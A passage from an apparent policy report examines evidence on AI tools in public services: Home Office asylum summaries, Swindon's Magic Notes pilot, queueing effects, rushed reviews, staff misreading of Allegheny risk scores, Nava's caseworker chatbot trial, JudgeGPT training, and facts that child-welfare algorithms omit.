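Both figures are task times from logs that the participants filled in themselves. The summary tool trial had two eight-week phases, with 60 staff using the tool in the first, 45 in the second, and 15 working without it in each. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, or about three per person in each phase, which is so few that they may have left many out. In the search pilot, 50 people with the tool logged 270 cases, about five each, while 30 people without it logged 214, about seven each. Uneven record-keeping could explain this difference, but the logs provide no evidence that the minutes saved led to more decisions.

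The department chose the units because they were available, and it published averages without showing how much times varied between cases or changed from week to week. It did check that the two groups in the search pilot had similar mixes of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so an easier caseload is less likely to explain the 37-minute difference.

The saving from summaries has a larger gap. Technical specialists checked every summary before staff saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Staff handled those cases in the usual way. Spread over all cases, a saving of 23 minutes on the other 91% comes to 20.9 minutes, before counting the specialists' time:

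net saving = 0.91 × 23 − minutes to check one summary

If a specialist needs 21 minutes to compare a summary with a long transcript, the check takes up all the time the summary saves. The Home Office could drop this check in normal service, but caseworkers would then receive the faulty summaries. The pilot did not measure how long caseworkers take to notice and correct a faulty summary.

Users had doubts even about the summaries that passed. Of the 26 people who answered the survey, six (23%) were not fully confident in the information, and only 42% thought the summary gave them the right amount. Some interviewees saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. Of the 39 people who answered the survey about the search tool, 79% were confident that it represented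 the policy documents accurately, but only 54% said they would keep using it.

The tools probably save some time, since the evidence from the interviews and logs is consistent. It is still unclear how much time they save per case or whether they shorten anyone's wait. Sampled decisions passed quality checks about equally often with and without the tools, but the department did not publish the size of the sample. It recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards. In *Asylum*, the Home Office minister Norris (2025) told Parliament in November that all asylum decision-makers had access to the search tool and that a full rollout of the summaries would follow in the new year.

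### Swindon's shorter conversations

In November 2026 the British government published the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), non-statutory guidance for England, mainly for local authorities. The Department of Health and Social Care promoted it in a press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), which cited a pilot of Magic Notes in Swindon. The press release credits the tool with a 63% reduction in administrative time and says the average time to write up a Care Act assessment, which establishes what care an adult needs, fell from 4 hours to 1.5. That is a 62.5% reduction, so the two figures probably describe the same result.

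The pilot was small. From April to July 2024, 19 social workers and one support officer used the tool in 184 meetings, or about nine each, according to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024). The meetings included mental capacity assessments and other conversations, and the council does not say how many were Care Act assessments. Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*, a case study from a network for public sector technology staff, adds that the evaluation used baseline time studies and practitioner surveys. Neither account mentions a comparison group working without the tool during the same months, so other changes at the council could have contributed to the result.

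The time a write-up took before the pilot is also uncertain. The council gives an average of four hours, but Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* gives the time as "up to four hours". If four hours was the longest write-up and the average was three, the saving would be 50%, which would be closer to results elsewhere. Community Care reports that Ealing Council calculated a 44% to 50% reduction in admin time, and Somerset's figure was 46%.

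Another benefit the government cites is a shorter conversation with the person being assessed. According to the press release, its length fell from 90 minutes to 30, while Swindon Borough Council reports a fall to 35. On the council's figures, the shorter conversation accounts for 55 of the 205 minutes saved on each assessment.

Those 55 minutes may not be a gain. Social workers who don't have to take notes don't need to pause, and some told the researchers in the three-council study that they could engage far better with the person in front of them. An exhausted person may well prefer half an hour to an hour and a half. But a social worker who talks to her for only a third as long could also miss the fall she was embarrassed to mention, or the daughter who can't go on caring for her. The stated purpose of the tool is to give social workers more time with people, and here they spent less.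 The council should count time saved on the write-up as a saving, but it should count a shorter conversation as one only after checking that the assessment is at least as good.

A council could have experienced social workers listen to a sample of recordings, with the consent of the people recorded, and list the needs that were missed. It could also ask people a few weeks later whether they had said everything they wanted to, and count how often staff had to ring back. Councils seem to do little of this. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils, as well as senior staff, about such tools and found that councils' evaluations focus on efficiency rather than on the people who receive care.

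### How a small saving can shorten a long wait

Much of an applicant's wait may not depend on how fast staff work. If an employer takes three weeks to answer a letter, saving 12 minutes at the officer's desk barely shortens the wait. But where cases are queuing for staff, a small saving on each case can shorten it considerably.

The simplest model of a queue treats the office as a single desk that takes cases in order. Cases arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a day, and handling times vary widely around an average that would let the office finish μ cases a day if it were always busy. As long as μ is larger than λ:

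average time in the system = 1 / (μ − λ)

If an office receives 9 cases a day and can handle 10, a case spends an average of 1 / (10 − 9) = 1 day there. Only a tenth of that day is work on the case, and the rest is waiting behind others. Cutting handling time by a tenth raises capacity to 10 / 0.9, or about 11.1 cases a day, and the average time falls by more than half, to 1 / (11.1 − 9), or about 0.47 days. The effect is much smaller when arrivals are well below capacity.

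| Arrivals per day | Average days in the system before | After cutting handling time by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 9.5 | 2.00 | 0.62 |

The gain disappears if managers respond by cutting capacity by a tenth, which brings capacity back to 10 cases a day and the average time back to a full day. Errors also reduce the gain, because reopened cases rejoin the queue. If 8% of finished cases come back and each takes as long as a new one, arrivals rise from 9 to about 9.8 a day, and each pass through the office takes an average of 0.75 days instead of 0.47.

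When an office receives more cases than it can handle, the backlog keeps growing, so the average wait never stabilizes. If 11 cases arrive each day and staff can handle 10, the backlog grows by one case a day. The same tool would raise capacity to just above 11 cases a day, but a backlog of 100 cases would still take about 900 working days to clear.

Real queues can be worse because people who give up try again. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) models the call centres for food benefits in Missouri, where applicants had to complete an interview. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and some plaintiffs in a lawsuit had rung ten to twenty times without getting through. Close to half of all denials were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, rather than ineligibility. A court found that the state had violated applicants' right to due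 process.

The standard formula for staffing a call centre assumes that callers who hang up do not ring back. Daw and colleagues find that the formula gives too low a staffing level, because people who need food will try again. In their model, an agency needs fewer new staff to shorten waits if it also makes other changes, such as shortening calls or requiring renewals less often. Shorter calls help only if they settle the matter. If an assistant ends calls sooner but leaves applicants unsure which documents to send, they will ring again.

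### Reviews that take seconds

Times can also reveal that a safeguard has stopped working. An officer who approves a one-page summary of a 50-page transcript eight seconds after opening it has not read the summary, let alone compared it with the transcript. One such case may be a slip, but if a third of approvals take under ten seconds, the agency has in effect automated those decisions, even if its policy requires human review.

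Average review times can hide rushed reviews, because a few long reviews can offset many instant ones. The agency could use the sandbox trial to time careful reviewers on each type of case, take the fastest time as a rough minimum, and count how many live reviews fall below it. Some tasks, such as confirming that a form has a signature, take only seconds. A long review doesn't prove that the officer was reading, so the log should also record whether they opened the source documents. Forcing staff to wait two minutes before they can press "approve" would mostly lead them to do something else in that time.

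Careful checking takes time. Some social workers interviewed about Magic Notes said it made assumptions, and one said it could add details nobody had discussed. They caught these because they had time to compare the notes with what they remembered. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that such tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that failing to review the notes properly could have serious consequences.

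Quotas can take that time away. In the office where the tool cuts a case from 40 minutes to 28, an officer with seven hours a day could finish 10.5 cases before and, at 28 minutes each, 15 now, so a manager may set her target at 15. But the extra reopened cases add an average of 7.2 minutes per case, which brings the total to 35.2 minutes, or about 12 cases a day. To reach 15, she has to spend less time on each case. If she stops checking to save time, more cases will come back and the target will be even harder to meet.

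Community Care reports that the British Association of Social Workers has asked whether time saved by AI will go into relationships with people or into larger caseloads. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) cites the association's survey of 350 social workers, who worked an average of 45 hours a week, 29 of them on paperwork or at a computer and 11 face to face with families. Cutting those 29 hours by 46%, as in Somerset, would free about 13 hours, which would more than double the time with families if all of it went there.

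Social workers would probably use some of the time saved to work less overtime rather than make more visits. In another of the association's surveys, 63% of social workers said they worked between 1 and 15 extra hours a week to finish their work, and most of those surveyed were not paid for the overtime. Going home on time benefits them and may persuade some to stay in the job, but it doesn't produce more visits. Research in Practice concludes that assumptions about how social workers use the time they save need closer examination. An agency should decide before the trial how staff will use that time, hold quotas steady until it knows how many cases come back, and then compare visits, caseloads and overtime with the figures from before the tool arrived.

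## Finding what staff need to know and do not

Some cases come back to an office because an officer did not know something. She may not have known what the tool predicts, which records it uses, how old they are or where it tends to fail. Or she may not have known the rules and services she works with, such as whether a full-time student can get food benefits.

The same mistake can come from either gap. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells an officer that a cash gift from a relative doesn't count as income, and she repeats this to a client. She may not know the rule, or she may know it but assume that the chatbot has a newer version. The agency can find out by asking officers the same question without the chatbot. If most of them get it right alone but wrong with the chatbot, they need to learn when to doubt the chatbot, and another course on income rules will achieve little.

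### Tests, predictions and logs

A short comprehension test is the quickest way to start. Officers answer six or eight questions, each about something that could change a decision, such as whether a score reflects a report made last week. They should take the test before any training, because a test held only afterwards can't show what the training added.

Multiple-choice results flatter staff, since some correct answers are guesses. If everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses at random:

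share who know = (share correct − share expected from guessing) / (1 − share expected from guessing)

On a question with four options, guessing is right 25% of the time. If 40% of officers answer correctly, only (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20% know the answer.

An officer can pass such a test and still be unable to apply what she knows to a case. To check this, a tester can give her a file and ask what the tool will recommend, then change one fact and ask whether the recommendation would change. If she expects a score to rise because the caller sounded frightened, but the model uses only old records, she has misunderstood its inputs (the next section covers facts that a model lacks). Someone who always guesses the average score will sometimes be close, so testers should check whether officers' predictions are more accurate than that.

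Officers should also state how sure they are of each answer. If they are at least 90% sure of 200 answers but get only 140 right, the 60 mistakes are the most dangerous kind, because people are unlikely to look up what they think they know. Asking staff how well they know a subject is a poor substitute for testing them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with people who used a chatbot to find information, those who rated their own familiarity higher were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

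Logs of the questions staff ask colleagues and the searches they make in the manual show which gaps in their knowledge they are aware of. The agency should compare these logs with its record of errors. If officers search for the rules on students 60 times in a month and make two mistakes on them, they are coping. If they search for the rules on self-employment three times and make 20 mistakes, they probably don't realise they are getting them wrong. Managers should see the totals by topic rather than by officer, or staff will stop asking questions.

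A tool's logs leave out staff who never open it. At the GSA, the US agency that manages federal property and purchasing, 35% of employees used a new internal chatbot at least once in its first five weeks. Employees' training needs differed with how much they used it, so a pilot should interview non-users too.

### Reading a score of 18 out of 20

Allegheny County's child welfare tool gives call screeners a number from 1 to 20, which is easy to misread. According to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), the model used more than 100 factors to give each child two scores. One was the risk of removal from home within two years if the county investigated the report, and the other was the risk of a new report within two years if it didn't. Screeners saw only the highest score on the report.

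The meaning of a score of 18 out of 20 depends on how the developers built the bands. If each band covers five percentage points of predicted risk, the score means a risk of 85% to 90%, which is close to the 90% a screener might reasonably assume. But if the developers ranked past cases by predicted risk and cut the list into 20 equal groups, the score means that the child ranks above 85% of past cases. It does not directly measure how likely removal is.

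In an invented example, a county ranked 20,000 children in this way, with 1,000 in each band. Over the next two years, it removed 2,000 of them from home.

| Score | Children | Removed within two years | Actual share | Share if read as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 45% |
| 18 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 100% |

In this county, children who score 18 have a 25% risk of removal. The risk could not be 90%, because bands 19 and 20 would then be at least as risky, and the top three bands alone would contain 2,700 removals. The score isn't proportional to the risk, because a child who scores 18 has about six times the risk of one who scores 9.

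Showing only the highest score can mislead screeners in two more ways. If a report names three children and their scores are unrelated, the chance that at least one scores 18 or more is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, compared with 15% for a single child. Siblings' scores tend to be similar, so the real figure would be lower, but an 18 on a large family's report is still less unusual than it looks. The 18 might also be the score for a new report rather than for removal, and a screener who sees only one number can't tell which.

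To detect the misreading, a tester could ask, "Of 100 children who score 18, about how many will the county remove within two years?" Screeners should write in a number, because a list of options might give the answer away. Replies near 90 point to the misreading. If 12 of 40 screeners gave such a reply, the share in a large department could plausibly be from 18% to 45%. The tester should also ask what the score predicts and whether it applies to one child or the whole family. The tester must take the correct answers from the developers' methodology rather than a manager's memory of it.

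The misreading may not affect decisions if screeners rely mainly on the call itself. A sandbox trial can test this by giving all screeners the same reports and telling a randomly chosen half of the screeners that the county removed 25 in 100 children with a score of 18. If that half investigates fewer reports scored 18, while both halves treat reports scored 1 alike, the misreading was probably leading to needless investigations.

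Live decisions alone wouldn't show whether staff understand a tool. The Allegheny tool flagged some reports for automatic "screen-in", which made investigation the default but did not require it. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the flag 61% of the time. In the other 39% of cases, screeners may have had informed reasons to disagree, or some may have misunderstood the flag.

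### Nava's trial with 125 caseworkers

The best evidence on gaps in staff's knowledge of the rules comes from a chatbot designed by Nava, an American public-service software company. The chatbot is for caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. These caseworkers don't decide claims, but they cover a dozen or more programmes and can't be expert in all of them.

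*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, estimates that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) give the academic account of the trial in *LLMs in social services*. The two teams overlap, and Chen works for Nava.

The researchers searched official audits of food benefit cases for common mistakes by agency staff. They used GPT-4 to turn these into 770 multiple-choice questions, and former or serving auditors checked the answers. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 questions. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions. The other 94 saw one with every question, which language models had written earlier, so nobody was using a live chatbot. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

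The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly, and the caseworkers with suggestions 70.4%.

gain in percentage points = 70.4 − 49.0 = 21.4

relative gain = 21.4 ÷ 49.0 = 44%

Nava's 40% must be a relative gain, because a gain of 40 percentage points would have taken caseworkers to 89%, and even those with nearly perfect suggestions reached only 76%.

The average also depends on the mix of suggestions the researchers chose. More than half the assisted caseworkers saw suggestions that were at least 96% accurate, and they gained 27 points. Those who saw suggestions that were 80% to 93% accurate gained 24 points, and those who saw suggestions that were 53% to 73% accurate gained 8. Nava's real chatbot got between 76% and 82% of the test questions right, so its effect probably lies between 8 and 24 points. On a set of 89 questions, its accuracy fell from 85% to 76% when the researchers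 removed the answer options, which clients don't supply.

The baseline is low because the questions were deliberately hard and the researchers asked caseworkers not to use Google or other tools. Allowing for guesses, the control group knew the answers to roughly a third of the questions. At work, a caseworker could look up the rule or ring a colleague, so the gain over ordinary practice is likely to be smaller.

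### When the chatbot was wrong

The researchers had plausible wrong suggestions for 35 questions, and compared how caseworkers answered these with a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

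The chatbot's correct suggestions helped most on hard questions, where caseworkers lacked the knowledge themselves, while its wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy ones. Three-quarters of unaided caseworkers knew the answers to the easy questions, so most of the mistakes on them can't come from ignorance of the rules. Caseworkers abandoned what they knew because they couldn't tell that the chatbot was wrong. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match), and they were about as likely to agree with a poor chatbot as with a good one.

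Caseworkers also failed to follow some correct suggestions. Those who received only correct suggestions from the chatbot still got just 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues consider this under-reliance the larger problem as chatbots improve.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps at all:

break-even accuracy = loss from a wrong suggestion / (loss from a wrong suggestion + gain from a correct one)

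On easy questions, a wrong suggestion lowers staff accuracy by 45.3 points and a correct one raises it by 10.4, so the chatbot must be right 81% of the time to avoid lowering their accuracy overall. The break-even accuracy is 56% on medium questions and 17% on hard ones. The estimate for easy questions is based on only four questions, and a real chatbot is probably right more often on easy questions than on hard ones. Still, an agency that knows only a chatbot's average accuracy can't tell whether the chatbot is causing staff to make mistakes on questions they used to answer correctly.

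Chen and colleagues also conclude that tools like this especially help newer staff, but the trial gives little support for that, since years of experience were only weakly related to how well caseworkers did.

### The 14-week pilot

Nava also tested the chatbot in everyday work, on a website that caseworkers in Los Angeles County already used to check clients' eligibility. The pilot lasted 14 weeks and involved 61 caseworkers from six organisations. About a third of the people in the trial also took part. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use fell over time and was highest at sites where staff had taken an active part in training and their organisation kept reminding them of the tool.

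When asked, 40% of respondents were enthusiastic about recommending the chatbot. The overall score, the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of detractors, was 11, so about 29% were detractors. Chen and colleagues call the evidence on whether the chatbot reduced the burden of learning the rules or the stress of the job promising but inconclusive, because the sample was small and too few people answered the final survey. However, Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the evaluation, states that the tool reduced the burden of learning the rules.

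Caseworkers' reasons for not using the chatbot are more informative than the usage figures. Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) lists five. Some caseworkers ran so few benefit checks that they forgot the tool existed, and some preferred official websites out of habit. Others wanted local information that it didn't have, such as nearby shelters. Some feared that its rules were out of date and asked for a "last updated" date on every answer, which would probably help them more than a training session. The fifth group felt they already knew the answer. Some of them surely did, but unaided caseworkers were wrong more than three-quarters of the time on the trial's hard questions, so comparing confidence with correctness would be most useful for this group.

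### Training Pakistani judges

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested what training adds to having access to an AI assistant. They built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with Pakistan's judicial academy. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes, and cites the passages it finds. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges from 118 districts into three groups.

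- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, with six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks and practical assignments.
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges got the general course without JudgeGPT.

The targeted course covered drafting, summarising and legal research, and had judges practise checking the assistant's citations against the source. Judges who took it logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, compared with about 10 logins and 25 prompts for those who took the general course. Judges who took the targeted course also used the assistant more for editing and summarising and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check.

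Access without targeted training clearly led to much less use than access with it, but the trial is weaker evidence that such access had no other effect. The share of judges who called themselves frequent users of generative AI rose by about 13 percentage points with targeted training, and by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount with the general course. The comparison between the two smaller groups could reliably detect only effects of about 17 points or more, so it could easily have missed an effect of about 13 points.

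Districts where more judges had targeted training also resolved more cases. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had the training, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, and appeals didn't rise. If all the extra cases came from the trained judges, each would have resolved about 31% more. That is a large increase from an assistant they consulted about five times a week, so the estimate may be too high. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without the training. The trial can't show this because the researchers didn't estimate how access alone affected the number of cases resolved.

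The researchers also did not test whether trained judges understood the assistant better or caught more of its mistakes. The chat logs show one gap in knowledge: nearly 60% of prompts were requests for information about law, procedure or legal concepts. A court could use such a log to decide what to teach next, whether or not it keeps the assistant.

### Training, redesign or taking the task away

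The number of staff who share a gap in knowledge is a good guide to the remedy. If three of 40 screeners misread a score, the agency can explain it to them. If 30 misread it, the score is badly presented, and the agency should replace it with a plain statement of how many children with that score it later removed from their homes. Facts that change often, such as the date of the latest records, should also be shown on the screen. Training is better for skills that a screen can't supply, such as choosing what to ask a chatbot and checking a citation.

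Redesigns need testing as much as training does, because a change that leads staff to trust good advice can also lead them to trust bad advice. Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding word-for-word quotations from policy documents so that caseworkers can check an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors whose own answer was wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% when it didn't. But doctors whose own answer was right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. Advice with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

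A change of tone may work better. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 85% of a chatbot's correct answers and 59% of its wrong ones in straightforward cases. When the chatbot wrote in the formal style of a health department, they followed 91% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones. An official tone could plausibly have made people less critical, so an agency's own staff may not react the same way.

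It makes sense not to use the tool for tasks that staff do well alone and where they can't recognise its mistakes, as with the easy questions in Nava's trial. An agency could have the chatbot answer only on topics where its own tests show that staff often go wrong, and send them to the manual for the rest. It shouldn't let staff choose according to how confident they feel, because they would then never consult the chatbot when they were confident but wrong. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that perhaps caseworkers shouldn't use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. That may go too far, because unaided caseworkers were usually wrong on hard questions. If the agency has enough specialists, referring these questions to them would be safer than having caseworkers answer with or without the chatbot.

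A common objection to training is that its effects fade. In the judges' trial, trained judges were still using JudgeGPT 40 weeks later, and the gap between them and the judges who took the general course kept widening, although the trained judges' use grew fastest at the start. This is limited reassurance, because people can go on using a tool long after they have forgotten its limits. An agency has to repeat the comprehension test, with new questions, after three and six months. If it gives a random half of the staff a refresher course between the two tests, it will also learn whether the refresher is worth the time.

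Staff turnover reduces the share of officers who know what they need to, even if most who stay remember their training. Suppose every officer passes the test after the first course, a quarter of them leave within a year, and the agency doesn't train their replacements. If 80% of those who stay still pass, only 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of officers know what they need to. Newcomers should therefore pass the test before they get access to the tool.

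Training can also go out of date when the tool changes. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) sets out the methodology of a second version, and Green's later description of the score mentions only removal from home, not new reports. If the county dropped the prediction of new reports, a screener who remembered her 2018 training would now be wrong about what a score of 18 means. Each new version should come with a short notice of what has changed and a new test on those changes.

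## Finding the facts the algorithm leaves out

An officer who fully understands a tool may still be right to reject its output if she knows something about the case that isn't among the tool's inputs. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a report to Allegheny County's child welfare hotline that received a low risk score. A relative was visiting the child, and the caller's allegations about this relative alarmed the staff. The tool had no data on the visit, so staff sent the case for investigation despite the score.

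One such case proves little about a tool. A pilot has to show which facts are missing, how often they come up and whether knowing them helps staff judge cases better than they could from the score alone.

### How a fact comes to be missing

Some facts are never recorded. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely. A standard hospital risk score for bleeding doesn't include them, and a patient's electronic record may not list them if she has rarely seen a doctor, but a doctor can ask her whether she takes them.

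Other facts exist only as free text. A caller's account of what happened goes into the call notes, but a model built on tables needs a number or a category. After staff asked for it, the type of allegation was added to the Allegheny tool in 2018, but only in broad categories such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict". Staff told Kawakami's team that not every conflict between parent and child is alarming, and the category doesn't show which ones are.

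The law keeps some facts out of the algorithm. Data protection law often stops an agency from reusing information that people gave for another purpose, such as treatment for addiction, and equality law may bar a model from using race or religion. An officer may learn the same facts in conversation, but she isn't necessarily free to act on them either, so the agency needs legal advice on what the model can use and what the officer can.

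Records also go out of date as households change. One Allegheny score seemed to be high mainly because the data included a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child.

The hardest cause to spot is a proxy target, an outcome the model predicts in place of the one the agency cares about. The Allegheny model predicts removals from home, which are easy to find in the records, whereas harm often isn't. But screeners said they were deciding whether a child was safe now, not whether the county would remove the child within two years. A dangerous visitor this weekend may make the child unsafe but barely change the chance of removal. Developers who test every possible input by how well it predicts removals could discard such a fact as useless.

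### What Allegheny's screeners knew

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Much of what these staff knew was about the reasons behind the records. For example, repeated reports about a family raise the score, but some come from parents who report each other during a custody dispute, and the data doesn't include the dispute. One screener found that a parent had a criminal record but had stayed out of trouble for ten years and seemed to have started a new life, so the screener judged the record irrelevant. A supervisor complained of high scores for teenagers reported only for skipping school.

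The interviews show what staff take into account, but not whether they are right to do so. For example, a parent who makes a report out of spite may still be telling the truth. Staff can also be wrong about what the algorithm leaves out. One screener said that allegations had no effect on the score, then saw it rise after adding new ones. An agency should check every supposedly missing fact against the developers' list of inputs.

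De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) offer some statistical support for the staff's judgement in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes, even when rejecting a score required a supervisor's approval. Kawakami and colleagues think staff noticed the errors by drawing on facts the tool lacked. That is plausible, but screeners could also read many of the family's records, so a badly wrong score might look odd even to someone who knows nothing else about the family.

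### How caseworkers in Colorado explained their disagreements

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used recordings of meetings, which are better evidence than interviews. In the 41 meetings, caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and decided which to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home within two years. The model used 460 predictors from child welfare and public benefits records, but nothing from the report being discussed. Teams with access to the score discussed each report before opening it.

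Caseworkers welcomed a score that fitted their view and moved on. They looked for an explanation only when the score clashed with what they had decided. They found mid-range scores useless because they had to choose between investigating and closing the case.

Some caseworkers thought the tool relied too heavily on a family's history, so a child from a family new to the services would score low however serious the latest injury was. Others thought it gave too much weight to certain risk factors, especially alcohol. Caseworkers cared about a parent's drinking mainly when it endangered the child, for instance if the parent drove drunk. They also thought the tool lacked context, such as whether the person making the report was trustworthy, which adults the child actually lived with and whether a social worker was already helping the family.

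Some of these explanations are better evidence than others of what the model left out. The latest injury was certainly missing, since the model used nothing from the current report. The complaint about alcohol is weaker evidence because caseworkers were guessing at how the model worked. They also assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although the model didn't use them. And they gave their explanations after seeing a score they disliked, when people tend to look for reasons to keep their decision.

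They nearly always kept it. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 made a team reconsider a child's cuts, which might have been scratches. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to pass on allegations of sexual abuse to colleagues already looking into the same child's case.

The researchers also found no clear link between scores and decisions, which they take as further evidence that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. But the lack of a link is surprising, because if caseworkers and the model were both good at spotting the same danger, caseworkers would investigate high-scoring children more often even without seeing the scores. They may have been judging something different from the model, as in Allegheny. The sample is also too small to rule out a link. On the published figures, the odds of an investigation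 could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times as high when the score is ten points higher.

### Recording and coding the reasons

Douglas County had staff make their own judgement before they saw the algorithm's output, which is a good start for a study of missing facts. An agency can improve on this by having each officer record her provisional decision and the facts that mattered most to it. Because she records these facts before she sees the output, they can't be excuses she thought of afterwards.

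She then sees the output and gives a reason if she disagrees. If the output is a score, the agency must first define disagreement, for instance as closing a case that scores 18 or more, or investigating one that scores 5 or less. It needs reasons for both kinds of disagreement. Allegheny required a written reason from staff who closed a case with a score of 18 or more, but that rule would not record a case that scored low despite a dangerous visitor. The agency should also examine the facts that officers listed in a random sample of cases where they agreed with the output. In Douglas County, nobody questioned a score that confirmed the team's view, so a study of disagreements alone would miss any facts the algorithm left out in those cases.

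Two people read the reasons separately and put each into a category. They measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, discuss the differences and rewrite any category they keep applying differently. For each reason, they note the fact it rests on, how the officer learned it and whether the agency already holds it. In an invented pilot with 400 cases and 80 disagreements, the result might look like this.

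| Main reason for disagreeing | Disagreements | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
| Caller is in a custody dispute with the parent | 22 | Call notes |
| Adult in the records no longer sees the child | 17 | Known from the phone call |
| Danger is not immediate | 15 | Model has a different target |
| Another team is already helping the family | 12 | Another department's database |
| No specific fact given | 14 | Unknown |

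The 15 reasons about immediate danger suggest a problem with the target, which adding an input would not solve. The 14 reasons that cite no fact may reflect haste, or a real clue that the officer couldn't easily put into words. A researcher should ask her about each one within a few days, while she still remembers the case.

The agency can use these counts to decide which facts to investigate first, but they don't measure how much each fact matters. If 100 of the 400 cases involved a custody dispute, for example, staff cited it against the score in only 22 of them. The agency also needs to know how often each fact occurs across all cases, and whether cases with it turn out differently from similar cases without it. Rare facts can matter most when they occur, but a small sample can miss them. The agency needs about 150 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case with a fact that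 occurs in 2% of cases.

Staff also have to believe that honest answers are worth giving. Some in Allegheny went along with scores they disagreed with because they thought managers were watching how often they overrode the tool. They rarely received a useful reply to their written reasons, some replies only explained why the score was right, and some staff gave up. An agency should promise not to use the reasons to assess individual officers, and should regularly tell staff what it has done about the facts they reported.

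### Testing whether staff know something more

Coding shows which facts staff believe are important. Alur, Laine and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether staff judgement contains information that the model lacks. The test compares cases that the model treats alike. If staff have nothing to add, the cases they worry about should turn out no worse than the others:

P(bad outcome | same inputs, staff worried) = P(bad outcome | same inputs, staff not worried)

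Suppose 200 cases have the same score, and staff recorded whether they were worried before seeing it.

| Staff view | Cases | Turned out badly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Not worried | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 44 | 22% |

If the staff's worry were unrelated to outcomes, about 22% of the 80 cases, or 17 to 18, would have turned out badly. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 40% and 10% less than once in 10,000 tries, so staff appear to be using information the model does not have.

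The extra information also makes the predictions more accurate. A common measure of a prediction's error is the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a bad outcome as 1 and a good one as 0. Predicting 22% for all 200 cases gives an average squared error of 0.172. Predicting 40% for the cases staff were worried about and 10% for the rest lowers the average by about 13%, to 0.150.

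However, staff can improve on the score without knowing any fact the algorithm leaves out. Two families can get the same score, one because of many old reports and the other because of a recent arrest, and staff may be better than the algorithm at judging recent arrests. To show that a fact is missing, the agency has to compare cases with the same inputs, not just the same score.

Alur, Laine and colleagues tested whether doctors' decisions drew on facts missing from a risk score, using data on 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, the standard measure of risk for such patients, uses nine facts, including pulse and blood pressure, but omits whether they take blood thinners. The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine facts, then made 1,000 copies of the data and randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within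 pairs. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, the swapped decisions should have been about as good as the real ones.

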